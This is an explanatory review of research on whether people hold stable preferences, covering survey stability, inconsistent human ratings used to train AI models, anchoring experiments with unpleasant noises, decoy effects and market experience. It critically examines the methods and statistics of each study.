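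Converse found that party loyalty, which voters use at every election, was far steadier than opinions about electric power, which fits the order that the philosophy of basic values predicts. General values are harder to place in this order, because the Dutch correlations of about 0.53 are only a little above Converse's figures for policy, while those of Vecchione and colleagues are well above them. These comparisons are rough because the surveys used different questions and scales.

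### Ratings that train AI models

Developers now collect judgments much more specific than these. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people score a language model's responses or choose between them. Developers train a second model to predict these judgments, then train the language model to produce responses that the second model scores highly. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers have put great effort into combining people's judgments and very little into checking whether the judgments express preferences at all.

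They divide ratings into four types. The examples come from PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for AI responses, and each shows one person scoring the same response more than once. The last column shows how Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 such cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100.

| Type | What is behind the rating | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference: the person answers because the task requires it | A friendly greeting in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
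| Constructed preference | A preference the person forms from whatever stands out at the time | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | A misunderstanding or a lapse of attention | A response that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | A real view, which may not have fully settled | A response agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 | 1 |

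They recommend that developers treat each type differently. Developers should discard non-attitudes or give them less weight, and fix the task when it produces artefacts. Constructed preferences carry some information, but developers should ask better questions and interpret the answers cautiously. Only genuine preferences are fully suitable for training, and where these differ between people, a model should reflect the variety.

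The examples are striking, but it is hard to tell how common they are. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of very similar prompts that one person had scored at least 15 points apart, and found 136 among 683 pairs, or 20 percent. A much larger count in their appendix gives 55 percent. In more than half of the 136 pairs, however, the AI's responses were not identical, so the person may have had a good reason to score them differently. The 44 cases are the pairs that remained when the prompt, response and model all had to match. Because the researchers selected these cases for being inconsistent, the cases can't show how often people are consistent.

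The researchers also sorted the 44 cases by hand, partly by whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They judged that nobody could have one about an exchange of greetings, which helps explain why they classified all 18 inconsistencies on small talk as non-attitudes. They acknowledge that they can't observe what people were thinking, and that a very unstable constructed preference would look the same as a non-attitude.

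The rater who gave a greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100 may instead have known that the greeting was fine but had no idea what number a fine greeting deserves. The people in the 1979 experiment similarly had no dollar figures in mind for causes of death. If so, the rater would have given the same answer every time when asked to choose between the greeting and a rude one.

### Different words for the same request

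Ghafouri and colleagues tested the effect of wording with a second dataset, PluriHarms, in which 100 people in the United States scored the harmfulness of requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. Nobody scored the same request twice, but the researchers found three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent. People's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points in about 17 percent of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other version.

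People were most consistent where the answer was easiest, as they were with Nielsen and Rigotti's gambles. Only 5 percent gave very different scores to two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, compared with 22 percent for two questions about finding security flaws in an app and 24 percent for the requests about the reactor.

One researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and the raters may not have agreed. One version of the reactor request mentions ignoring alarms, and the other mentions maximising power output. The second scored about 15 points lower on average. Many raters probably thought it was a less worrying request. Sher and McKenzie would say that the raters had learned something from the wording.

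### Removing the inconsistent raters

The most practically important result is that inconsistent raters can change the outcome when developers combine people's judgments. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated votes by five raters at a time on whether each request in PluriHarms was harmful, counting a score above 50 as a yes. They report that removing the more inconsistent raters reversed the majority for 18.6 percent of the requests and moved the average score by more than 13 points.

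To decide who was inconsistent, they grouped the requests by type of harm, such as privacy or self-harm. For each rater and type, they calculated

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the type ÷ average variance of random sets of the same rater's scores

A ratio of 1 means that a person's scores for privacy requests vary as much as a random selection of her scores. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign of weak or missing preferences, but the ratio doesn't compare two answers to the same question. Someone who thinks a few privacy requests are dreadful and the rest are harmless will have a higher ratio than someone who gives them all 80, but she may have read the requests more carefully.

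The effect of removing the less consistent raters also looks smaller than the headline figures. The 13 points is the gap between the average scores of the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half. If both halves gave the same number of scores, removing one would move the overall average by about half as much. The appendix reports that the majority reversed on 17 of the 150 requests in PluriHarms, or about 11 percent, when only the more consistent half voted, and on 11 requests when only the less consistent half did. The figure of nearly 19 percent combines both counts. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, since a vote of five people can easily go either way on a request that divides raters evenly.

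The more consistent raters considered the requests more harmful, with a correlation of −0.65 between a rater's inconsistency and average harm score. A developer who removed the inconsistent raters would therefore get stricter judgments as well as more consistent ones. Those judgments would not necessarily be better, and Ghafouri and colleagues say it remains open whether such filtering improves the models trained on them.

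*PluriHarms* (2026), which introduced the dataset of the same name, reports that predictions tailored to individual raters were significantly more accurate than predictions based on a consensus. This is also evidence that the scores are far from random, since tailoring would not help if people scored at random. It does not prove that each person had a view about each request, because tailoring would also help if some people merely had a habit of giving high scores.

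### What a changed answer can show

A better test is to have people make the same comparison twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI responses to their own past queries, then compared the same pairs three days later without seeing their first answers. They preferred the same response both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68 percent. The figure was 74 percent when they had first called one response much better, and 59 percent when they had called it slightly better.

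These numbers are close to the 70 percent in the invented example, but they don't mean that 60 percent of people were tossing coins. With so few comparisons, the true figure could easily be 10 points higher or lower. People could also rate the responses "about the same", and someone who moved from "slightly better" to "about the same" counted as having changed sides, even though they may have been nearly indifferent on both days.

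A different question can produce much steadier answers. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of two AI responses on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again in the opposite order, none of their ratings moved by more than one point, yet they agreed only modestly with one another. Disagreement between people is therefore poor evidence that any one of them is inconsistent. Developers often have only one rating per person, though, so they can't check each person's consistency directly.

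Someone who changes her answer may have had no preference, but she may also have misread the question, been indifferent, changed her mind, or had a weak preference that something else outweighed on one occasion. Ghafouri and colleagues think that if a person picks one response in 75 percent of contexts, it can be reasonable to treat that as a weak preference and train a model on it. They object when the changes depend on something irrelevant, such as the order of the responses, because a model may then learn to exploit it.

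Consistent answers can mislead too. Suppose a developer asks which response is more helpful, and one rater always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" while another takes it to mean "comforting". Each rater will give the same answers on every retest, and the developer will think they want different things from an AI system when they have only interpreted the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters about how they understood the task.

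A developer who suspects that raters have no preference could also let them say so, as Nielsen and Rigotti did with gambles. If, as with gambles, raters mostly said they didn't know in the comparisons where others contradicted themselves, developers would have reason to think that many of the changed ratings came from gaps in people's preferences. They could then find those gaps without asking everyone twice.

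## Experiments on how experience forms preferences

People who answer a survey may have formed their preferences over many years, or never formed any, and a survey doesn't record how this happened. Experimenters can start with something unfamiliar to participants, control what experience each group gets, and see whether their choices become stable. Several researchers have done this with unpleasant noises, which few people have had to choose between.

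### Twenty noises and four kinds of practice

For *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Steve Hoeffler and Dan Ariely recruited 84 students to listen to noises that sounded a bit like an emergency broadcast alert. The noises varied in loudness, length and the number of points they earned, and the students believed most of their pay would depend on the points they collected. Louder noises usually earned more points.

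Every group began with the same ten noises, presented twice. One group only read descriptions of the noises, and a second also heard them. A third group chose between each noise and another that was equally loud and long but earned fewer points, so the answer was obvious. The fourth group had to make real trade-offs, such as choosing between 0.15 points for six seconds at loudness 6 and 0.40 points for six seconds at loudness 7. The third and fourth groups then heard the noise they had picked.

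All the students then made the same 45 choices among ten new noises, moved a slider to show how sure they were, and listened to each noise they chose. At the end they divided 100 points among the ten noises to show how much they liked each one. Hoeffler and Ariely counted a violation whenever a student chose a noise but later gave it fewer points than the alternative.

| Comparison | What differs | Result |
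|---|---|---|
| Reading descriptions or also hearing the noises | Exposure | Students who had heard the noises chose faster afterwards, but total violations did not differ significantly |
| Hearing the noises or making easy choices | Choosing | No significant difference in total violations, speed or certainty |
| Easy choices or hard choices | Facing trade-offs | Students who had made easy choices were surer of themselves, but total violations did not differ significantly |
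| Early or late in the 45 choices | Repetition | Violations fell significantly in every group except the one that had started with hard choices |

Among students who had heard the noises without choosing, for example, violations fell from 35 percent of the first nine choices to 21 percent of the last nine. Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that facing trade-offs stabilises preferences fastest, since the students who had already practised on hard choices had less left to learn. This is plausible, but it relies heavily on the lack of a clear trend in one group of about 21 people. Violations could also have fallen if students' tastes were merely drifting, because choices made just before the final ratings would match those ratings better than choices made half an hour earlier.

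The results on certainty are clearer. Students who had practised on easy choices were the surest of their later choices, and those who had practised on hard ones were the least sure. Students who had heard the noises without choosing started out confident and became less so as they faced real trade-offs. Hoeffler and Ariely suspect that easy choices made students think they knew what they liked, when they had only learned that the task was simple. A researcher who asks the woman outside the café how sure she is of her $20 for the river may therefore learn more about how easy the previous questions were than about whether she had a value for the river.

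### Choosing once and choosing twelve times

Hoeffler and Ariely's second study tested the effect of a single choice. They showed 182 students pairs of products, such as two bicycles that differed in price, weight and wheelbase. Half the students chose one product from each pair, and the rest only read about the products. Every student then rated the importance of each feature and gave a range around the rating to show how precise it was. This is like asking the woman in the earlier river plans example for her weight on wildlife, w, and how far it could reasonably move in either direction.

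Students who had chosen gave slightly narrower ranges. When a third product appeared, the ranges of those who had only read about the first two narrowed as well, so a second look may have some of the same effect as choosing. The evidence for an effect of choosing is weak, though. If choosing made no difference, a gap at least this large between the two groups would occur about 11 percent of the time. The published figure is half that, apparently because it counts gaps in only one direction. Hoeffler and Ariely also had the students estimate what mattered to the average student, to keep them from simply deciding that they couldn't afford a $400 bicycle. The ranges therefore show how precisely students could guess other people's priorities, and ranges for their own priorities may not narrow in the same way.

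The third study asked students about their own preferences. Thirty-nine students each made 12 choices among three microwave ovens drawn from a set of six. After each choice, they gave their weights and ranges for price, capacity and power, and at the end they rated all six ovens. Over the 12 choices, they became faster and gave much narrower ranges. The share of choices that contradicted their final ratings fell from 60 percent in the first half to 49 percent in the second.

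That is an improvement, but about half the students' choices still contradicted their own ratings at the end, when they felt far more certain of what mattered to them. Picking blindly from three ovens would contradict the ratings about 67 percent of the time, and the students began only a little better than that. No group saw the ovens repeatedly without choosing, so the study can't separate the effect of repeated choice from that of looking at the same six ovens for longer or filling in the same form 12 times.

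Together, the three studies provide reasonable evidence that repetition makes choices more consistent, weaker evidence that making trade-offs does, and very little evidence that the act of choosing itself does.

### An orderly price from a random start

Plott's discovered preference hypothesis predicts growing consistency, but people who become consistent are not necessarily getting closer to what they wanted all along. The experiments that did most to show this are in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, where Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec gave people an irrelevant number before asking for a price. Psychologists call such a number an anchor because later answers tend to stay near it.

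In the first experiment, fifty-five business students looked at wine, chocolates, books and computer accessories, and said whether they would buy each one for a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then stated the most they would pay for each, knowing that their answers might commit them to buying one of the products. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95 percent of the students put a higher price on the keyboard than on a trackball, which suggests that they knew which of the two they valued more but not how much they valued either.

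Noises allowed a stricter test, because students could sample what they were pricing and had no shop price to remember. In the second experiment, 132 people heard a 30-second high-pitched tone. Some then said whether they would hypothetically listen to it again for 10 cents, others for 50 cents, and a third group saw no figure. Everyone then named the smallest payment they would accept to hear the tone for 10, 30 and 60 seconds, going through the three lengths three times. After each answer, a computer drew a random price. If it was higher than the price the person had named, she heard the tone and received the computer's price. Otherwise she got neither. Under this rule, people do best by naming their true minimum, since asking for more only risks losing a payment they would have accepted.

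People who had seen 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, compared with 40 cents for those who had seen 10 cents. Both groups raised their prices by similar proportions for longer tones. The gap between the groups did not close over nine rounds with real payments and real noise. A researcher who had studied only one group would have found steady, sensible prices and could easily have mistaken them for values people already held.

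Ariely and colleagues call this pattern coherent arbitrariness. In their account, a person starts with a range of acceptable prices. If the first price she considers is within that range, her values don't determine whether she accepts it, so an irrelevant influence can. She then treats that decision as a precedent, so if she agreed to pay $25 for an average wine, she will be willing to pay more for a better one.

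This resembles the experiment on causes of death, in which respondents agreed about relative seriousness but not about dollar amounts. Here the first question seems to have influenced how people converted noise into money. People don't need to make that conversion to compare two tones, which would explain why the ratios between their prices for different lengths were about the same whichever anchor they had seen.

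The third experiment raised the stakes tenfold, with tones of up to ten minutes. Ninety students first considered a price made from the first three digits of their social security number. Those with numbers above the median asked for $5.76 on average, and the rest asked for $3.55. Half the students priced the shortest tone first and half priced the longest first, and this order also affected the prices they asked for.

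| Length of tone | Average price, shortest tone first | Average price, longest tone first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | $3.78 | $2.01 |
| 300 seconds | $5.56 | $3.65 |
| 600 seconds | $7.15 | $5.16 |

Within each column, students asked for more money to listen to longer tones. But those who started with the shortest tone asked for more to listen for 100 seconds than the others asked for 300. Both groups had chosen a first price that depended only loosely on the tone's length, and had then adjusted up or down from it to stay consistent.

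The anchor did not seem to change how unpleasant students found the noise. The same students ranked five minutes of it against ten other annoyances, such as finding that the milk had gone bad, and its rank was not significantly related to their social security numbers. In a later experiment, students chose between half a minute of noise and half a minute with a finger in a tightened vise, and again the anchor made no significant difference. The arbitrary part of their valuations was largely in how they converted noise into money.

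This can also happen on scales other than money. In the last experiment, 59 people at Berkeley compared the noise with drinking a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar. Half first considered one minute of noise as the alternative to a medium-sized drink, and half considered three minutes. On average, the one-minute group would then endure 82 seconds of noise to avoid a drink, and the three-minute group would endure 162 seconds. Both groups would endure more noise to avoid a larger drink.

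### Whether practice could have corrected the price

The fifth experiment counts against the view that people took the anchor as a hint about what the noise was worth, which Sher and McKenzie's explanation of context effects might suggest. Forty-four students priced three different but similarly unpleasant noises, after considering 10, 50 and 90 cents in that order or in reverse. By the third noise, both groups had seen the same three figures. If the students had treated the figures as hints, the two groups should have reached about the same price, or the latest figure should have counted most. But the students who started at 90 cents asked for 63 cents, although they had just seen 10, and those who started at 10 cents asked for 45.

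A better reply from defenders of discovered preferences is that the high-anchor group in the second experiment may have had too little experience to find the right price. People in that group asked for so much money that they heard only 2.8 of the nine noises on average, compared with 4.5 for the low-anchor group. The right price was perhaps roughly 40 cents, since the low-anchor group asked for 40 cents and the group with no anchor asked for about 44. The high-anchor group would then resemble the players in Delaney and colleagues' shopping game who never bought the fruits they underrated. But everyone had heard the full 30-second tone before naming any price, so they had already experienced what they were pricing.

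Trading with other people did not remove the anchor's effect either. In the fourth experiment, groups of six to eight students bid against one another to listen to the noise for money. The three lowest bidders heard it and received the fourth-lowest bid. Everybody in a group had seen the same anchor, either 10 cents or a dollar. Bids within each group drew closer together over nine rounds, but the low-anchor and high-anchor groups stayed far apart, with average payments of 8 cents and 59 cents. Students could learn only from others who had seen the same anchor. A market that mixed students with different anchors, or one full of experienced traders, might have behaved differently.

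Later experiments suggest that anchors are usually less powerful than this. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) repeated the procedure and found very weak effects with ordinary goods and none with lotteries. *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (Maniadis, Tufano and List, 2014) repeated the experiment with noises and found a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2021) pooled the research on anchors and prices and found a moderate effect overall.

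So the keyboard prices, which differed by a factor of more than three, are a poor guide to how arbitrary most prices are. A weaker version of the point about repetition still holds. If an accident influences a person's first answer at all, and her later answers are consistent with that one, repetition will make the accident's effect look like part of her preference. A woman who first gave $20 for the river because a leaflet mentioned that sum may still be giving $20 ten years later because her preference has become stable.

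### Learning to answer one kind of question

In *Choice Construction versus Preference Construction*, Amir and Levav (2008) argued that practice can also teach people to choose from a particular menu without teaching them how to weigh the options' features. If a shop always displays a slower laptop to make a faster one more tempting, a regular customer may learn to look for the laptop that plainly beats another. This works every time, so she never has to decide how much speed is worth to her. When a menu has no obvious loser, she knows no better than a beginner what to choose. *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences* reports that Amir and Levav found people who had learned this way were less certain of how they weighed the features.

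That paper's own experiments, by Anyuan Shen and Shuguang Liu, suggest the opposite. In the first, students chose products in six categories. Some chose between two options, such as a music player with 2 gigabytes of storage and nine hours of battery life versus one with 4 gigabytes and six hours. Others also saw a decoy, such as a player with 3.5 gigabytes and six hours, which was plainly worse than the second player but not the first. A small control group did an unrelated task. About five minutes later, everyone chose again from the original two options and a compromise between them.

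People who are unsure how to weigh two features often choose the compromise option, so Shen and Liu treated that choice as a sign of uncertainty. The control group chose the compromise 49 percent of the time, students who had chosen from pairs 47 percent, and students who had seen decoys 31 percent. Students who had chosen the option that the decoy favoured took the compromise 28 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for those who had chosen the same option from a pair. Shen and Liu think students compared the features more carefully because of the decoy and so learned how to weigh them.

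They acknowledge that students in this experiment may have remembered their earlier choices better when a decoy had made those choices easy. A second experiment, with six choices of computer, gave a similar result and makes memory a less likely explanation. But even if the students learned how much weight to give a feature, they learned it partly from a decoy the experimenters had added. Had the decoy favoured the other music player, some of them might have learned to care more about battery life and chosen just as consistently.

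The findings therefore conflict on whether decoys help or hinder learning. Other work suggests that people can resist decoys with some preparation. In three studies in *Improving Preference Assessment* (Carlson and Bond, 2006), people who had already seen the levels that a product's features could take were less affected by decoys, by the framing of the choice, and by cues that brought one feature to mind. Carlson and Bond propose that people spontaneously form some valuation of the features when they first see them, and that this makes them less susceptible to context later. If so, exposure helps people more than Hoeffler and Ariely's first study suggests, at least when it shows them the range of what is available.

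Time may also help. Gaudeul and Crosetto (2019) found in *Fast then Slow* that a decoy's effect disappeared when people had time and a financial reason to revise their choices. An experiment that records only the first answer would not detect this.

### How quickly a decision's influence fades

Kivetz and colleagues report Simonson's criticism that most experiments on constructed preferences measure only immediate effects. One exception is *The Transience of Constructed Preferences* (Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues, 2008), which tracked people's preferences after they had decided.

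In the first experiment, 28 students imagined looking for a job in marketing. Before they knew of any offers, they rated how desirable they found features such as a private office or a 35-minute commute. They then received two offers. One paid $800 more than the industry average of $40,000 and included a good holiday allowance, but had a long commute and a cubicle. The other had a private office and a short commute, but less money and little holiday. The students chose one and rated the features again. A week later, after learning that both companies had moved out of the state, they rated the features a third time.

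By the time they chose, the students had come to like the good features of their chosen job more and to mind its drawbacks less. On a composite of all eight ratings, which could run from −5 to 5, support for the chosen job rose from 0.41 before the offers to 0.95 at the decision. After a week it was 0.10, not significantly different from the starting value. Simon and colleagues interpret the temporary change as a way of making a close decision easier. The change did not reverse preferences on average, since the students had already leaned towards the job they later chose.

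The second experiment, with 82 students, shortened the delay to between 10 and 15 minutes and added another pair of jobs. For the new pair, support rose from 0.84 to 1.56 and fell back to 1.01 after ten minutes. For the original pair, support also returned to about its starting level among students who had chosen the private office, but among those who had chosen the better-paid job it was 0.31 before the offers and still 1.19 at the end.

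Simon and colleagues summarise this as three groups out of four returning to their starting point within 15 minutes. But the exception was the larger of the two groups for that pair of jobs, with 63 percent of the students, and the average score across all students for the original pair had hardly fallen (from 0.97 to 0.90). The one-week result is also somewhat mixed, because the students' importance ratings for the drawbacks of the job they chose, on a scale from 0 to 8, fell from 5.7 to 4.6 at the decision and were still at 4.8 a week later. The sample was small, and only the questions at the decision named the companies, so students may have been rating a cubicle together with the salary that came with it.

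Still, most of the shift in desirability disappeared within a week, which seems hard to reconcile with prices for noise that barely changed over nine rounds. The difference may be that the students already had some feelings about salaries and commutes, which the decision exaggerated and which later returned to roughly where they had been. People have no existing price for hearing a high-pitched tone, so after they name one, they have no earlier price to return to. This explanation is untested, and the noise experiments lasted about 25 minutes, so they can't show whether those prices would have lasted a week.

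Simon and colleagues expect a decision to have a more lasting effect on preferences when its features are new to the person or when the person keeps thinking about it. Their students had no reason to think about the jobs again, but someone who regrets buying a car may reconsider the decision every time she fills the tank. Other studies have found that the effects of choosing lasted much longer, including one by Sharot and colleagues (2012) in which they lasted for years.

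### Concerns that people hold but forget to mention

All of these experiments told people which features to consider. In everyday decisions, people have to think of the features themselves, and they are surprisingly bad at it. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked business students to list everything that mattered in choosing an MBA programme, a choice they had all recently made. The students then saw a master list of 28 possible objectives, ticked the ones that mattered to them, and matched these to their own lists.

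The 62 students who completed the task properly ticked 13.6 objectives on average. Of these, 6.0 matched objectives they had written themselves, and the other 7.6 were ones they recognised as relevant but had not thought of. Some of the omitted objectives were important, since 71 percent of students had left out at least one of the five they then ranked highest, and 10 percent had left out the most important one.

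In a second study, executive MBA students ranked objectives about a week after listing their own, so that they would be less likely to remember which ones they had come up with. This time, 35 percent had missed the objective they ranked first. In a third study, 28 students looking for summer internships had a week to think about their objectives, with a reminder halfway through. They still missed an average of 7.9 of the 14.8 objectives they later ticked. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated the importance of the objectives they had listed at 7.4 on average, and of those they had missed at 6.8.

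Bond and colleagues also describe a real case from the 1990s, when Keeney interviewed 12 executives about the aims of Seagate Software, a company that Seagate Technology was forming from about a dozen others. The combined list had 39 specific objectives, of which the average executive had mentioned 14. The executives agreed that the whole list represented what the company wanted. Their agreement is weaker evidence of forgetting than the students' own ticks, because an executive can accept a colleague's aim for the company without having held it before.

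A sceptic could similarly argue that reading "alumni support" on a list may give a student a concern she didn't have a minute earlier, and that ticking a box takes no effort. But the students probably didn't tick boxes indiscriminately. In the internship study, Bond and colleagues added an objective that no student had mentioned, mentoring other employees, and students rated its importance at only 2.9 on average. People also leave out objectives that seem too obvious to mention. Still, neither point shows that a particular student had a particular objective before she read it.

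The evidence is better if people can produce the missing objectives without seeing them. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, asked 295 MBA students to list their objectives for an internship and then to look for more. Students who were told only to review their lists added 0.55 objectives on average. Those who first read that people usually miss more than half of their significant objectives, and that the missing ones matter just as much, added 2.77. Those who read this and were also challenged to find at least nine more added 4.87. Students rated the additions about as important as their original objectives, at 7.2 and 7.3 out of 9.

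The students got no hints about content in these versions, so whatever they added came from what they already knew and cared about. They might have recalled an objective or worked it out from something more general, and Bond and colleagues accept that people do both. Either way, the first list understated what the students valued. When the researchers asked 94 other students why they had missed objectives for choosing a poster, about half said they had thought too narrowly and about a third said they had not thought hard enough.

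Showing people examples can make their lists even narrower. In another experiment, students choosing an MBA programme saw four sample objectives before writing their own. They later recognised 10.8 objectives they had missed, compared with 7.9 for students who had seen no examples. Three of the four samples were about reputation or ranking, which may have kept the students focused on prestige. Someone who wants to know what a person cares about would do better to let her make a list unaided, press her for more, and show her a checklist only at the end.

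A forgotten objective can look exactly like a gap in someone's preferences. Suppose two women are choosing between two river plans, (8, 3) and (4, 6), scored first for wildlife and then for swimming. One has settled on weights of 0.41 for wildlife and 0.59 for swimming, so she slightly prefers (4, 6), by 5.18 to 5.05. The other has settled only on a weight for wildlife somewhere between 0.4 and 0.7. If the researcher has just been talking about otters and neither woman thinks of swimming, both will choose (8, 3), and both may change their minds when he mentions swimmers. The first woman will then choose (4, 6) as long as she remembers both objectives, while the second will still have no preference between the plans even when she considers both.

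## Familiarity and stakes in markets, surveys and medical choices

Students who put a price on an unpleasant noise have never bought or sold one, and little depends on their answer. Outside the laboratory, familiarity, frequency and stakes come in other combinations. People know their morning coffee well and buy it often, but little is at stake. An intensive care nurse may know ventilators well but never have had to decide whether she would want one herself. A dying patient deciding about a ventilator has a great deal at stake and will probably choose only once. Comparing such cases gives some idea of what each condition contributes, although researchers can seldom change one and hold the other two fixed.

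### Familiar goods and borrowed prices

Economists usually trust what people buy more than what they say in surveys. Schläpfer and Fischhoff think this comparison often confuses the effect of the method with the effect of how well people understand the task. People mostly buy familiar things from shops that display prices, while surveys tend to ask about goods that nobody sells, such as rivers. Purchases may look more consistent because buyers understand the task better, rather than because they spend real money.

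Schläpfer and Fischhoff's *Task familiarity and contextual cues predict hypothetical bias in a meta-analysis* (2012) tests whether familiarity and cues help explain hypothetical bias, the difference between what people say they would pay and what they do pay. Standard theory doesn't predict this bias, because it assumes that a person values a good equally whether or not the payment is real. Earlier analyses used variables from that theory and found no consistent pattern. Adding variables for the familiarity of the task and the cues available substantially improved the statistical models.

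This supports their proposal only loosely. A woman with a firm value of $20 may still say $40 when the question is hypothetical, because she can be generous without paying. So hypothetical bias isn't a direct measure of whether people had a preference. Anyone who combines published studies also has to infer how familiar each task was to its participants.

The studies are hard to compare. In *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, Murphy, Allen and colleagues found 59 studies that reported both stated and actual values, and kept 28, which gave 83 comparisons. The median ratio of stated to actual value was a modest 1.35, but a few ratios were extreme, and the largest was 25. They coded each comparison with yes-or-no variables, such as whether the good was private or public and whether the participants were students. In one version of their model, whether the good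 was private made no significant difference. It did make a significant difference when they replaced the student variable with one for group settings, even though those two variables overlapped heavily.

The effect of familiarity would be at least as hard to isolate. In one study that Murphy and colleagues cite, what people said they would pay for a pint of strawberries was consistent with what they actually paid. Strawberries are familiar, but they are also a cheap, private good sold at a known price, and any of these traits could explain the consistency.

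*Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences* later tested the role of market prices more directly, in 22 studies that compare choosing with naming a price. The theory is that people who choose mostly compare the options in front of them, while people who name a price also think of what similar things cost elsewhere. A decoy should therefore influence the prices people name less than it influences their choices.

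In one experiment, people compared two apartments, one of 475 square feet that was 5 minutes from work and one of 650 square feet that was 15 minutes away. Some also saw a decoy of 700 square feet that was 35 minutes away. The decoy raised the share who chose the 650-square-foot apartment from 51 to 79 percent. Other people instead stated the most rent they would pay. Of these, 82 percent offered more for the 650-square-foot apartment without the decoy, and 80 percent did with it.

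If market prices produce this resistance, it should disappear when the options differ only in ways that hardly affect the price. The researchers tested this by giving about 1,400 people the same numbers under different labels. The figures 20, 10 and 8 were either the months since each apartment's last renovation, which affects rent, or the minutes to the nearest supermarket, which hardly does. The other feature was always the commute. The table shows the share of people who preferred the apartment that the decoy favoured.

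| What the numbers described | How people answered | Without the decoy | With the decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months since renovation | Choice | 19% | 43% |
| Months since renovation | Rent they would pay | 44% | 39% |
| Minutes to a supermarket | Choice | 49% | 65% |
| Minutes to a supermarket | Rent they would pay | 48% | 57% |

The decoy seems to have influenced rents as well as choices when people had no market price, although the rise from 48 to 57 percent fell just short of conventional statistical significance. Someone pricing a river cleanup is in much the same position as the people comparing supermarkets.

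Another experiment suggests that the steady answers came from market prices rather than the participants' own valuations. About 400 British people imagined moving to an American city where apartments rented for an average of either $1.50 or $3.00 per square foot. The median rent they would pay for the 475-square-foot apartment was $712.50 at the lower price and $1,425 at the higher. Those figures are exactly 475 times the price per square foot, so many people had probably just multiplied, which would explain why their answers were orderly.

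The resulting ranking may also differ from the one a person would act on. In one of the restaurant experiments, a third of people chose a four-star restaurant fifteen minutes away over a five-star one 25 minutes away. Only 2 percent of those who stated prices would pay more for dinner at the four-star one. Someone can reasonably think the better restaurant deserves a higher price and still not feel like driving there. A researcher who wants to know where she would rather eat would get a steadier answer by asking about money, but possibly to the wrong question. (With 98 percent of people already on one side, a decoy also had little room to show any effect on prices, though this doesn't apply to the renovation experiment.)

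### Whether trading changes people

People often demand more to give up something they own than they would have paid to get it. A woman who would have paid $3 for a mug may refuse to sell it for less than $7. Economists call this the *endowment effect*, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that she had a single value for the mug.

In *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (2003), John List studied people in two real marketplaces and found that the endowment effect weakened as trading experience increased. Practice could have changed them, or people who hate parting with things could be less likely to become traders, in which case the experienced traders would have had little endowment effect from the start.

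List tested the two explanations and concluded that experience played a significant role. In a second paper with the same main title, List (2011) ran a field experiment that gave people market experience instead of waiting for them to seek it out. That experience eliminated the anomaly, so selection can't be the whole explanation, although it may still help explain why traders at an ordinary market behave as they do.

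A trader who shows no endowment effect may still not know what a thing is worth to her. Suppose she would at first pay $10 for a collectible card and sell it for no less than $20. After a month of watching such cards sell for $14, she gives $14 as both prices. *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?* (2003) gives two possible explanations. She may have learned to act on a preference she already had, or the market price may have shaped her preference, which the paper calls the shaping hypothesis. Her two prices now match in either case. The laboratory auctions for unpleasant noise make shaping plausible, because students within each group came to agree while groups with different anchors stayed far apart.

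Experience seems to protect people from anchors. *Field Experiments on the Anchoring of Economic Valuations* (Alevy, Landry and List, 2015) found that an irrelevant number could influence some consumers when the situation was new to them, but found no evidence that it influenced experienced ones. In the second experiment, the effect of anchors was only temporary. The goods were peanuts and collectible sports cards, according to a passage quoted by Collins in *Replicating anchoring effects*. Sports card dealers who ignore an anchor may do so because they know what the card sells for. If so, the finding leaves open how they would value a card with no market price.

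The experienced consumers had also chosen to gain their experience, so List's question about selection applies here too. Dealers are both familiar with cards and practised at trading them, and to separate the two, researchers would need people such as collectors who can identify every card but have never sold one. Trading probably adds feedback that familiarity alone doesn't. A dealer who pays too much finds out when she tries to sell, whereas someone who has walked beside a river for thirty years has never paid for a cleanup and then seen whether it was worth the money.

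### Larger payoffs and repeated penalties

Experiments on preference reversals can test whether higher stakes matter when people have had little practice. In a preference reversal, people choose a safe bet over a long shot but put a higher price on the long shot. If they do this because they can't be bothered to think, offering more money should make them consistent.

Slovic recounts several attempts by economists to get rid of the reversals. Werner Pommerehne and two colleagues raised the payoffs and made one bet in each pair worth more on average, but a substantial proportion of people still reversed themselves. Robert Reilly increased the possible losses and put the money on a desk in front of each participant. Reversals became somewhat less common than in Grether and Plott's experiments, but many remained.

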